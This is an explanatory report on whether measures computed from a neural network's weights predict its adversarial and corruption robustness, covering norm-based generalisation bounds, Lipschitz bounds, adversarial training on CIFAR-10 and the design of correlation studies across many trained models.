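# Weight-based complexity measures as predictors of neural network robustness

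## What is a complexity measure, and what kind of robustness is it meant to predict?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network and gradually changes the weights until the outputs match the labels. The weights are then fixed, and anyone who has them can compute numbers that summarise them, such as how large they are overall, how many are close to zero, or whether a few directions dominate a layer. Researchers have asked whether these summaries predict how well the network will do on images outside its training set, including images altered by an attacker or degraded by fog or blur. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

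*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines a complexity measure as a quantity that tracks some aspect of generalisation. Lower complexity should usually mean a smaller gap between training error and error on new data. The measure may depend on the trained network, the training algorithm and the training data, but not on held-out data. A weight-based measure is computed from the network's weights, sometimes together with the initial weights or the margin (defined below).

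### A network as a chain of matrices

The simplest kind of network treats an image as a long list of pixel values, the vector x. The first layer multiplies x by a weight matrix W₁ and then applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result. The usual choice of φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer does the same with W₂, and so on. Leaving out constant offsets, a network with d layers is

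f(x) = W_d φ(W_{d−1} φ(… φ(W₁x))).

The network outputs one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Without φ, the chain of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. Most image classifiers use convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, but a convolutional layer is still a linear map, so it can also be written as a matrix.

A matrix stretches some input directions more than others. Its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, give the standard definitions of three quantities built from them:

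- The spectral norm is σ₁, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.
- The Frobenius norm is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which equals the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
- The Frobenius-to-spectral ratio, or stable rank, is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm.

The matrix diag(3, 4) stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 4, so its singular values are 4 and 3. Its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, its spectral norm is 4, and the ratio of their squares is 25/16 ≈ 1.56. For any nonzero matrix, this ratio lies between 1 and the rank, which is 2 here. The matrix diag(0, 5) also has a Frobenius norm of 5, but it stretches only one axis, so its spectral norm is also 5 and the ratio is 1.

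Doubling diag(3, 4) to diag(6, 8) doubles both norms and leaves the ratio at 1.56. This matters because the size of the weights is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the last layer of a network by 10 multiplies that layer's norms and every class score by 10, but the classes keep the same ranking, so every prediction stays the same. Two networks that classify every image identically can therefore have different norms, whereas this kind of rescaling does not change the ratio.

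Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero or close to zero, and a sparsity figure means little without the threshold for "close". Sparsity also differs from a low ratio. A 100 × 100 identity matrix is 99% zeros, but it stretches every direction equally and so has the highest possible ratio, 100. A 100 × 100 matrix of ones has no zeros and a ratio of 1. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies structured compressibility, in which a few neurons or a few singular directions hold most of a layer's weight. The matrix of ones is compressible in the second sense, even though it is not sparse.

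The margin on an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Jiang and colleagues summarize each network by the 10th percentile of its margins over the training set, which is less sensitive to outliers than the minimum.

The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for very simple networks, as Barsbey and colleagues note, but an upper bound is easy to compute. No layer can magnify a change by more than its spectral norm, and ReLU never magnifies a change, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound for the whole network. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed a bound for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier.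 These bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000.

A correctly classified image stays correctly classified under any change shorter than its margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. For example, if a change to the input can move the margin by at most 10 times the length of the change, an image with a margin of 2 stays correctly classified under any change shorter than 0.2. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives this rule, which is the most direct reason to expect the weights to contain information about robustness.

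### Attacks, adversarial training and corruptions

Szegedy and colleagues also coined the term "adversarial examples". They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would flip the prediction. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. Random noise is far less harmful. When noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to people, the network still classified about half of them correctly, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth the size of that noise reduced accuracy to zero.

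An attack needs a budget, because without one it could replace the whole picture. An L∞ budget of ε lets each pixel value change by at most ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255, which is 8 steps on the brightness scale of 0 to 255. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, and 0.5 is a common choice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every one by the full 8/255 produces a change of L2 length 1.74, more than three times that L2 budget.

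The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, it computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's loss (the number that training is meant to lower), moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change that exceeds the budget. More steps make the attack stronger.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a teaching tool. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

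minimise over the weights the average of max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} loss(f(x + δ), y),

where y is the correct label and δ the change to the image. In practice the algorithm attacks each batch of training images using the current weights, computes the loss on the altered images, updates the weights to lower that loss, and moves on to the next batch. Standard training is the same loop without the attack. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a 7-step attack at 8/255. Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, where standard training of the same architecture could reach 95.2%. Against a one-step attack it kept 56.1%, and against 20-step PGD it kept 45.8%.

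Those last two figures describe one network under one budget, which is why a robust accuracy is incomplete without the attack. It is also incomplete without the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists results for PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks that fall from 46.95% at 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. These results use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that has become the usual test. The public leaderboard RobustBench also uses AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 98 adversarially trained models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at 8/255. Their robust accuracy averages 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images.

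Most damage to images is not caused by an attacker. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built test sets from 15 kinds of corruption, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C is the version for CIFAR-10. These corruptions are not tailored to the network, so the score is an average over a range of conditions, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst perturbation within a small size limit. There is no obvious reason why one complexity measure should predict both.

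### What a measure may be asked to predict

"Robustness" can refer to several quantities, and the studies use different ones. Jiang and colleagues ranked networks by the generalisation gap, which involves no attack or corruption. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues) uses the robust generalisation gap, and Barsbey and colleagues used the adversarial robustness gap. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) uses the corruption gap and a variant that starts from clean test accuracy instead of training accuracy.

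| Target | Definition | If a measure correlates positively with it, networks with high values of the measure tend to |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap | error on clean test data minus error on the training data | lose more accuracy on new data |
| Robust accuracy | share of test inputs classified correctly under a specified attack | withstand the attack better |
| Robust generalisation gap | error under attack on test data minus error under attack on training data | lose more of their training-set robustness on new data |
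| Adversarial robustness gap | loss on attacked inputs minus loss on the same inputs unattacked | suffer more from the attack |
| Corruption gap | training accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted or perturbed test images | lose more accuracy on damaged images |

The table includes the robust generalisation gap because adversarial training overfits badly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that fitted its whole training set under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on test images under attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long training makes the overfitting worse. In their replication of the CIFAR-10 experiment, test error under attack fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while training loss under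 attack kept falling.

But a network with a small gap can still have low robust accuracy. Suppose that under the same attack, model A correctly classifies 95% of training images and 50% of test images, while model B correctly classifies 48% and 44%. A's robust generalisation gap is 45 points and B's is 4, yet A is more accurate on the test images. Robust test accuracy equals robust training accuracy minus the gap, so ranking models by gap and by robust test accuracy is guaranteed to give the same order only when all the models have the same robust training accuracy.

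Real networks produce more extreme cases. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) measured error under attack for two copies of VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, on CIFAR-10. The copy with standard training got every training and test image wrong, so the gap between its training and test error was zero. The adversarially trained copy, the only one with any robustness, had 0.02% error on training images and 58.92% on test images, a gap of 58.90 points.

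The other gaps have the same weakness. A network that gives the same scores to every image has an adversarial robustness gap of zero, because no attack can change its output. Mądry and colleagues saw something close to this when small networks they trained against a strong attack ended up predicting one fixed class. Nakai and colleagues warn that choosing the network with the smallest corruption gap can favour one that does worse on both training and corrupted images.

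The meaning of a correlation's sign therefore depends on the target. Throughout this report, a positive correlation means that the measure and the target rise together. A correlation of +0.4 means that networks scoring high on the measure tend to do worse if the target is the robust generalisation gap, but better if the target is robust accuracy. A complexity measure that works as intended should correlate positively with the gaps and negatively with robust accuracy.

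### Why read it from the weights?

The plainest reason to predict robustness from the weights is that it takes much less computation than attacking the network. The Frobenius norm takes one pass through the weights, and the spectral norm takes little more. It can be estimated by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles along the direction the matrix stretches most. A 20-step PGD attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images needs 200,000 gradient computations for each network, and AutoAttack needs even more computation. Kim and colleagues had 1,344 networks to test and used 10-step PGD for most of the work, partly because AutoAttack would have taken too much computing.

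Measures that use the weights alone also need no test data or choice of attack, though measures that include the margin need the training set. That would help anyone choosing between trained networks without labelled images from the conditions the networks will face in use. An attack can show that a network fails but not that it is robust, because a stronger attack may still succeed, as the drop from 56.1% to 45.8% illustrates. A small enough bound on the Lipschitz constant, together with a large enough margin, rules out every attack within a given budget.

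Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. But a bound like AlexNet's 790,000 is also far too large to guarantee any useful robustness. For networks with bounds this large, the value of a weight-based measure depends on whether it ranks trained networks roughly in order of robustness.

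## Which measures are computed from the weights, and why should they matter?

Most weight-based measures started out as a term in a generalisation bound, a theorem that puts a ceiling on a network's error on new data. The ceiling usually has the form

test error ≤ training error + √(μ/m),

where m is the number of training images and μ is the complexity measure. It holds with high probability over the random draw of the training images. When μ is much smaller than m, the network cannot do much worse on new images than on the ones it has seen. In practice μ is usually far larger than m, so the ceiling lies above 100% error. Jiang and colleagues point out that the proof of such a bound then gives no evidence that the measure drives generalisation.

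The table below lists the main measures. W_i is the weight matrix of layer i, W_i⁰ is the same matrix before training, ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm and γ is the margin. The last two columns concern changes to the weights that leave every prediction the same. One multiplies the last layer by 10. The other multiplies a layer by 10 and divides the next by 10, which leaves even the scores unchanged because the ReLU function φ satisfies φ(10a) = 10φ(a).

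| Measure | Formula | Changes if the last layer is 10 times larger? | Changes if scale moves between layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | number of weights | no | no |
| Sum of squared Frobenius norms | Σ‖W_i‖_F² | yes | yes |
| Product of Frobenius norms | ∏‖W_i‖_F² | yes | no |
| Product of spectral norms | ∏‖W_i‖₂² | yes | no |
| Product of spectral norms over margin | ∏‖W_i‖₂² / γ² | no | no |
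| Distance from initialisation | Σ‖W_i − W_i⁰‖_F² | yes | yes |
| Path norm | sum over all input-to-output paths of the product of squared weights | yes | no |
| Summed Frobenius-to-spectral ratio | Σ(‖W_i‖_F² / ‖W_i‖₂²) | no | no |
| Sparsity | share of weights no larger than a threshold | yes, if the threshold is a fixed number above zero | yes, if the threshold is a fixed number above zero |
| Power-law exponent α | slope fitted to each layer's eigenvalues, averaged over layers | no | no |

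Jiang and colleagues also use a version of the sum of squared Frobenius norms that stays the same when one layer's weights are multiplied by a positive constant and another's are divided by it. This version, d(∏‖W_i‖_F²)^{1/d} for a network with d layers, is the smallest sum that such rescaling can reach.

### Counting the weights and measuring their size

The oldest bounds use the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of network can label in every possible way. For a fully connected ReLU network with d layers of h neurons, it grows roughly as d²h². Eight layers of 512 neurons give μ ≈ 16.8 million. With the m = 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √(μ/m) is about 18, although the error cannot exceed 1. The VC dimension is also the same for every network of a given architecture, however training went. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett,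 Foster and Telgarsky (2017) raise the more basic objection that standard networks can fit even random labels, so an analysis based only on the labellings they can produce cannot distinguish them from the set of all possible functions.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) note in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* that how well a linear classifier generalises depends on its norm and margin, not on how many weights it has. Norm-based measures extend this idea to deep networks. One such measure, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, appears in a generalisation bound, but Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) show in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* how quickly it grows with depth. Suppose that every layer has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. No layer stretches any input, yet each squared Frobenius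 norm is r, and the product of these squared norms over d layers is r^d. With r = 10 and eight layers, that is 100 million.

Distance from initialisation measures how far training moves the weights from their random starting values. Those values contain no information about the images, so only the movement away from them can encode the training set. A network that fits its data after a short move has had less room to memorise. Computing the distance requires both the initial and final weights, and people who download a trained network often don't have the initial ones.

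The path norm is the sum of a network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is 1. For example, a network with one input, one output and two hidden neurons, whose incoming weights are 1 and 2 and outgoing weights are 3 and 1, has a path norm of 1²·3² + 2²·1² = 13. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes neither the function nor the path norm, but it raises the squared Frobenius norm of the first layer from 5 to 104. The path norm is the only norm in the table that rescaling a single neuron this way never changes. Such rescaling can change the spectral norms and even the Frobenius-to-spectral ratio.

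### Where the spectral norms and the ratio come from

Bartlett and colleagues proved the best-known bound of the norm-based kind. They define the spectral complexity of a ReLU network as

R = ∏‖W_i‖₂ · ( Σ (‖W_i − M_i‖₂,₁ / ‖W_i‖₂)^{2/3} )^{3/2}.

The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ adds up the lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors, and M_i is a reference matrix that one has to choose before training, such as zero or the initial weights. If no input is longer than B, then, ignoring logarithms,

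test error ≤ (share of training images with margin below γ) + B·R / (γ√m).

The proof approximates the infinitely many possible weight matrices with a finite set. The product of spectral norms appears because a small error in one layer is multiplied by at most the spectral norm of each later layer. The other factor measures how many approximating matrices are needed for each layer.

Dividing the product of spectral norms by the margin is essential. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and saw the product keep growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off. Dividing by the margin removed the growth. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that a margin bound is also not valid without the spectral norms, because larger weights inflate the margin without improving the classifier.

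They also proved a partial converse. For any limit on the product of spectral norms, some ReLU networks within that limit match random labels to a degree proportional to it. So no bound that covers all networks within the limit can omit the product. They found no matching result for the second factor, so it is unclear how much of that factor is a by-product of the proof.

Neyshabur and colleagues derived a similar bound with a proof that shows where the Frobenius-to-spectral ratio comes from. They used the PAC-Bayes framework, which adds random noise to the trained weights and considers how much the network can tolerate. Weights that tolerate a lot of noise need little precision, so they cannot store many details of the training set.

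1. Move scale between the layers until all have the same spectral norm, β. The function does not change.
2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. In a layer with h neurons, the noise matrix has a spectral norm of about σ√h, up to logarithms.
3. Noise in one layer passes through all the others, each of which can magnify it by β. The scores therefore move by at most about d·B·β^{d−1}·σ√h.
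4. To keep the predictions safe, this must stay below a quarter of the margin γ. The largest permitted σ is about γ / (d·B·β^{d−1}·√h).
5. The PAC-Bayes theorem charges a price of ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of all squared weights. Up to constants, inserting σ gives (d²B²h/γ²) · β^{2d} · Σ(‖W_i‖_F²/β²).

Here β^{2d} is the squared product of the spectral norms, and the final sum is the summed Frobenius-to-spectral ratio. The full bound is

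test error ≤ (share of training images with margin below γ) + O( √( d²B²h · ln(dh) · ∏‖W_i‖₂² · Σ(‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂²) / (γ²m) ) ),

apart from a small term for the probability that the bound fails. The Frobenius norms measure how much weight the network has to describe, and the spectral norms measure how carefully one has to describe it.

Bartlett and colleagues' final version is never worse than this one, up to logarithms, as both groups acknowledge. But the PAC-Bayes version shows more clearly when a norm bound can beat a parameter count. Neyshabur and colleagues found that even in the most favourable case, where the product of spectral norms and the margin cancel out, the ratio in a typical layer has to be well below h/d. For eight layers of 512 neurons, that means well below 64, when the ratio could be as high as 512. Unstructured random matrices do not meet this condition, so the bound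 can improve on counting parameters only if the weights have some special structure, such as a few dominant directions or many inactive neurons.

### Compression, low rank and sparsity

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, gave what is probably the most intuitive reason for caring about such structure. Suppose that a trained network f has a much simpler stand-in g whose scores differ from f's by at most γ on every training image. If g has q parameters with v possible values each, there are only v^q candidates for g. A set that small can hardly contain a network that fits m images by luck, and standard probability theory gives

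test error of g ≤ (share of training images on which f's margin is below γ) + O( √(q·log v / m) ).

This is parameter counting again, but it counts the parameters that the network needs and not the ones it has.

The ratio ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖₂² limits how many singular values are needed to approximate a weight matrix W. If we delete every singular value smaller than δ‖W‖₂ and k remain, then ‖W‖_F² ≥ k·δ²‖W‖₂², so k is at most the ratio divided by δ². An h × h matrix of rank k can be stored with about 2hk numbers instead of h². Arora and colleagues therefore call the sum of this ratio over the layers a natural measure of the "true parameter count". How small δ has to be depends on the margin and on the product of the spectral norms, since later layers may magnify the error from the deletion. Combining these steps gives Neyshabur and colleagues' bound again, with a much shorter proof.

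The argument covers only the compressed network. Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) closed this gap in *Compression Implies Generalization* with a framework that extends the bounds to the original network.

Sparsity matters for a similar reason. Arora and colleagues show that a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1, and a margin of γ on inputs of length 1, can be replaced by one with about 1/γ² nonzero weights, up to a constant. For a margin of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 weights, however many the original had. Sparsity also affects some norms directly. A hundred weights of 0.1 have the same Frobenius norm as a single weight of 1, but their absolute values add up to 10 instead of 1. The first version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound used this sum, so for a given Frobenius norm it was smaller for matrices with a few large entries. The final version adds up the lengths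 of the neurons' weight vectors instead, so it is smaller for layers whose weight is concentrated in a few neurons, whether or not those neurons have many near-zero weights.

All these bounds are still enormous for real networks. Arora and colleagues computed them for a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, and the smallest of the earlier norm-based bounds was about 10^15, far above the number of weights. They attribute this to the assumption that every layer magnifies errors by its full spectral norm. When they added random noise to a layer's input, scaled to a tenth of the input's length, the noise's relative effect shrank quickly as it passed through the higher layers. This happens because a trained layer's weight matrix strongly stretches the directions that carry an image's signal, while random noise spreads over all directions, most of which the matrix stretches only weakly.

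A bound built on this observation gave much smaller numbers. One late layer with 2,359,296 weights counted as only 22,735 effective parameters, about 1%. But one early layer with 589,824 weights counted as almost 3.5 million, so the method does not compress every layer. It also has to measure how each layer transforms the training images, so the result depends on those images as well as the weights.

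Ledent and colleagues' 2025 bounds return to the weights and ask what follows when the matrices are approximately low-rank. For each layer they use a sum of the form

Σ_j (σ_j/σ₁)^p,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value and p is a number between 0 and 2. At p = 2 this is the Frobenius-to-spectral ratio. As p falls towards 0, it approaches the rank, because every nonzero singular value then counts as 1. For the matrix diag(3, 4), the sum is 1.56 at p = 2, 1.75 at p = 1 and 2 in the limit. Their theorem holds for all choices of p at once, so one can pick the best value for each layer. The product of spectral norms enters with the exponent 2p/(p + 2), which fades to zero along with p. Low values of p therefore remove the term that makes the older bounds explode, at the cost of counting small singular values more heavily.

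In the low-p limit, the number of training examples needed grows as h²·r·d, where h is the number of layers, r is the rank, and d is the number of neurons per layer. Parameter counting gives h²·d² instead. Ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, a network with eight layers of 512 neurons and rank 20 would need about 655,000 examples rather than 16.8 million, which is still more than ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

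Weight decay, which is part of many training recipes, also gives a reason to expect low rank in practice. It penalises the sum of squared weights. Ledent and colleagues recall a theorem about networks without ReLU, whose layers multiply out to a single matrix A. The smallest sum of squared weights with which d layers can produce A is d·Σσ_j^{2/d}, where the σ_j are the singular values of A. With eight layers the exponent is 1/4. Two singular values of 4 then contribute 2.83 to the sum, while a single one of 5.66, which gives the same Frobenius norm, contributes 1.54. Weight decay in a deep network therefore favours a few large singular values, and later work has found similar effects with ReLU under certain conditions.

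### Shape without a bound

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, divide measures into "scale" metrics, such as norms, and "shape" metrics, which ignore overall size and describe how a layer's singular values are distributed. Their own shape metric, α, is the exponent of a power law fitted to the upper part of the distribution of eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where W is the layer's N × M weight matrix. These eigenvalues, λ, are the squared singular values of W divided by N, and in the fitted power law their density falls off as λ^{−α}. If α = 2, eigenvalues near 10 are a hundredth as dense as eigenvalues near 1, and if α = 4, a ten-thousandth. A low α therefore means a heavy tail, in which a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest.

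The case for α comes from statistical mechanics and observation. Martin and Mahoney report that layers of well-trained networks nearly always have heavy-tailed eigenvalues, and that α tends to be at or slightly above 2 in networks that generalise well. They argue that training builds correlations into the weights and that these correlations produce the heavy tail, so a lower α should go with better performance. No theorem uses α to bound test error. Fitting α also requires choosing where the tail begins, and α can change with that choice, whereas a norm has only one value.

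Martin and Mahoney also study AlphaHat, which combines scale and shape. It is Σ α_i·log λ_i^max over the layers, where λ_i^max is the largest eigenvalue of layer i. The Frobenius-to-spectral ratio counts as a shape metric under their definition, since it equals the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest. A heavy tail usually makes this ratio low, but the ratio depends heavily on the largest eigenvalue, whereas α describes the whole tail.

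### From the margin to a safe radius

The arguments so far concern clean images. The link to adversarial attacks comes from the product of spectral norms, which, as explained earlier, is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For an image x and a change δ, this means that

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ∏‖W_i‖₂ · ‖δ‖.

The margin is the difference between two scores, and an attack can lower one while raising the other. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the margin therefore moves by at most twice the change in the scores. An image with margin γ therefore keeps its label under every change shorter than

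γ / (2·∏‖W_i‖₂).

This safe radius contains the margin divided by the product of spectral norms, and the generalisation bounds contain the inverse of that quotient. A larger margin relative to the product therefore lowers the upper bound on clean test error and widens the safe radius. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) interprets the product as the network's sensitivity to its input and the margin as its confidence or "robustness". The Frobenius norm, the ratio and sparsity do not appear in the radius, so they can affect robustness only through the spectral norms, the margin or the slack in the inequality.

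That slack is large. With AlexNet's product of 790,000, an image with a margin of 10 has a guaranteed radius of about 0.000006. Changing one pixel value by a single step of 1/255, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, moves the image about 600 times that far. Guaranteeing safety against the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of at least 1.74, so a margin of 10 would require a product below 2.9 across all layers.

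The product overestimates mainly because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most always lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Take W₁ = diag(4, ¼) and W₂ = diag(¼, 4). Each has a spectral norm of 4, so the bound is 16. But W₂ undoes W₁'s scaling, so the network computes φ(x), which never magnifies a change. In a deep network, modest mismatches at every layer multiply into a huge overestimate. ReLU adds to it, since Arora and colleagues note that only about half of the neurons in a layer are active on a given image, and the inactive ones pass nothing on. The bound also covers every possible input, including ones that look nothing like a photograph.

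Arora and colleagues' finding that noise shrinks does not show that the true radius is large, because their noise was random and an attacker looks for the directions that random noise misses. Bartlett and colleagues also used random noise in a small test. Adding it to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins changed 5.86% of the labels, compared with 0.04% for high-margin images. This supports the idea that margins are informative about robustness, but only for different images within one network and without an attacker. Comparing two networks by their margins would require knowing how strongly each one magnifies changes, and the product of spectral norms is a poor estimate of that.

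### Should a robust network be large or small?

Capacity bounds rise with the number of parameters, which is a reason to expect larger gaps in larger networks. A separate line of theory, the law of robustness, concerns the Lipschitz constant a network needs to fit its training data, and it suggests the opposite.

In 2020, Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that a two-layer network with k hidden neurons that fits m random points on a sphere, each with a random label, must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(m/k). With more points, close neighbours have opposite labels more often, and the function must change more steeply between them. A network can fit such data with far fewer than m neurons, but according to the conjecture, it needs about m neurons to fit the data smoothly.

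Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with bounded weights. If the output weights form a vector of length at most A, and each hidden neuron has a weight vector of length at most B, then with high probability every such network that fits the data has

Lipschitz constant ≥ (c/(A·B)) · √(m/k),

where c is a fixed constant. For networks with L layers in which the absolute weights into each neuron sum to at most B, the minimum is c·√(m/(2B)^{2L}). With B = 1 it halves with each additional layer, so eight layers reduce √50,000 ≈ 224 to less than 1, leaving c aside. The constant in their general theorem is about 0.007, which makes the result informative about how robustness scales and not about any particular network.

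The weight limits appear in the denominator, so tighter limits raise the minimum Lipschitz constant. Husain and Balle see a possible trade-off here, because the generalisation bounds favour small weights. But the two-layer network's Lipschitz constant is also at most A·B·√k, which falls as the weights shrink. Both statements can hold because the law applies only to networks that fit the labels, and a network with very small weights cannot fit random labels. If we know nothing about the fit, low norms still suggest smoothness.

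Bubeck and Sellke extended the law in 2021 to nearly any smoothly parametrised model. The core of their argument is a count. Let D be the number of input values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and fix a function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, provided that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, as points on a sphere do. The chance that it matches the noise in one label is roughly exp(−D/L²), and the chance that it does so for all m labels is roughly exp(−mD/L²). A model with p parameters offers about exp(p) distinct functions. One of them can be expected to fit only if p is at least about mD/L², which gives

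L ≥ about √(mD/p).

A network with a Lipschitz constant near 1 then needs about mD parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 154 million, or 3,072 for each training image. The figure could be much lower, because natural images probably vary along far fewer than 3,072 independent directions.

This is consistent with the capacity bounds, because they give an upper bound on the clean generalisation gap that increases with p, while the law gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that decreases with p. A large network's Lipschitz constant may still be far above that lower bound, so size allows smoothness but does not guarantee it. The law also applies only when the labels are noisy and the network fits them more closely than the best possible predictor would, which excludes networks whose training stops before that point.

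Lipschitz constants have another weakness as a measure of robustness, because rescaling a classifier's scores changes the constant without moving the decision boundary. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest input of another predicted class. For finite sets of classifiers, and under the same condition on the inputs, they proved that this distance is at most about √(p/(mD)) if a classifier fits noisy data. With only about one parameter per example, every classifier that fits the noise therefore has a decision boundary close to typical inputs, and keeping the boundary well away from them again takes about mD parameters. The theorem also covers classifiers with jumps, such as networks with rounded weights. For ordinary networks, they proved a similar law using the margin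 divided by a Lipschitz constant, which resembles the quotient in the safe radius.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the law to the robust generalisation gap, here measured in squared loss and not in classification error. Let s² be the noise in the labels, e the training loss on clean inputs and ρ the attack budget. An attack can move the output by at most Lρ, so the training loss under attack is at most (√e + Lρ)². The test loss under attack cannot be lower than s². Therefore

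robust generalisation gap ≥ s² − (√e + Lρ)².

With s² = 0.25, e = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. If Lρ rises to 0.3, the guaranteed gap drops to zero. So among networks that fit noisy data equally well, the smoother one has the larger guaranteed gap, because the attack disrupts its fit to the training noise less. A measure that tracks the Lipschitz constant could then correlate negatively with the robust generalisation gap, even if networks with low values are more accurate under attack.

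More and colleagues also adapted Wu and colleagues' version of the law, which makes no assumption about the input distribution. It requires a Lipschitz constant of order m^{1/D}. For CIFAR-10, with m = 50,000 training images and D = 3,072 input dimensions, m^{1/D} is about 1.004, and doubling the training set would leave it almost unchanged. The strong predictions about size therefore depend on the isoperimetry condition, which nobody has established for natural images.

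## How is a correlation computed across many trained models?

No single network can show whether a measure predicts generalisation or robustness. Researchers therefore train hundreds or thousands of networks under different settings and look for a pattern across them. The basic procedure is:

1. Choose several training settings, such as depth and learning rate, and a few values for each.
2. Train a network for every combination of values.
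3. Stop every training run according to the same rule.
4. Compute the measure and the target for each finished network.
5. Compare the ranking by measure with the ranking by target.

### Choosing the settings

Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings: depth, width, weight decay, batch size (the number of images used for each weight update), learning rate (the size of the updates), optimiser (the rule for computing them) and dropout (the share of neurons randomly switched off during training). They tried three values of each, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They repeated the experiment five times on CIFAR-10 and also ran it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

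Kim and colleagues varied eight settings, including the architecture, the training method, the number of attack steps during training and the use of extra data. The values they chose give 1,536 combinations. Standard training uses no attack, so its combinations that differ only in the number of attack steps are duplicates. Without those duplicates, 1,344 networks remained, and they trained all of them.

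A correlation describes only the networks in the grid and may differ for another grid. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) trained ten networks for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size. When only depth varied on CIFAR-10, they found no measure that predicted changes in the generalisation gap much better than chance on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. One difference between the studies is that most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, while Dziugaite and colleagues' did not.

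### When to stop training

Jiang and colleagues found that giving every network the same number of passes through the training set creates a spurious predictor of the generalisation gap. Some settings make training faster, so those networks fit the training images more closely by the end, and the training loss alone can then predict the gap. A measure could score well just by tracking how far training had progressed.

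They therefore stopped each run when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99% on a typical training image. They preferred the loss to the training error because the error fluctuates more and can't be used to compare networks once it reaches zero. They discarded the fewer than 5% of networks that never reached 0.01. Since the remaining networks make almost no training errors, ranking them by generalisation gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test error.

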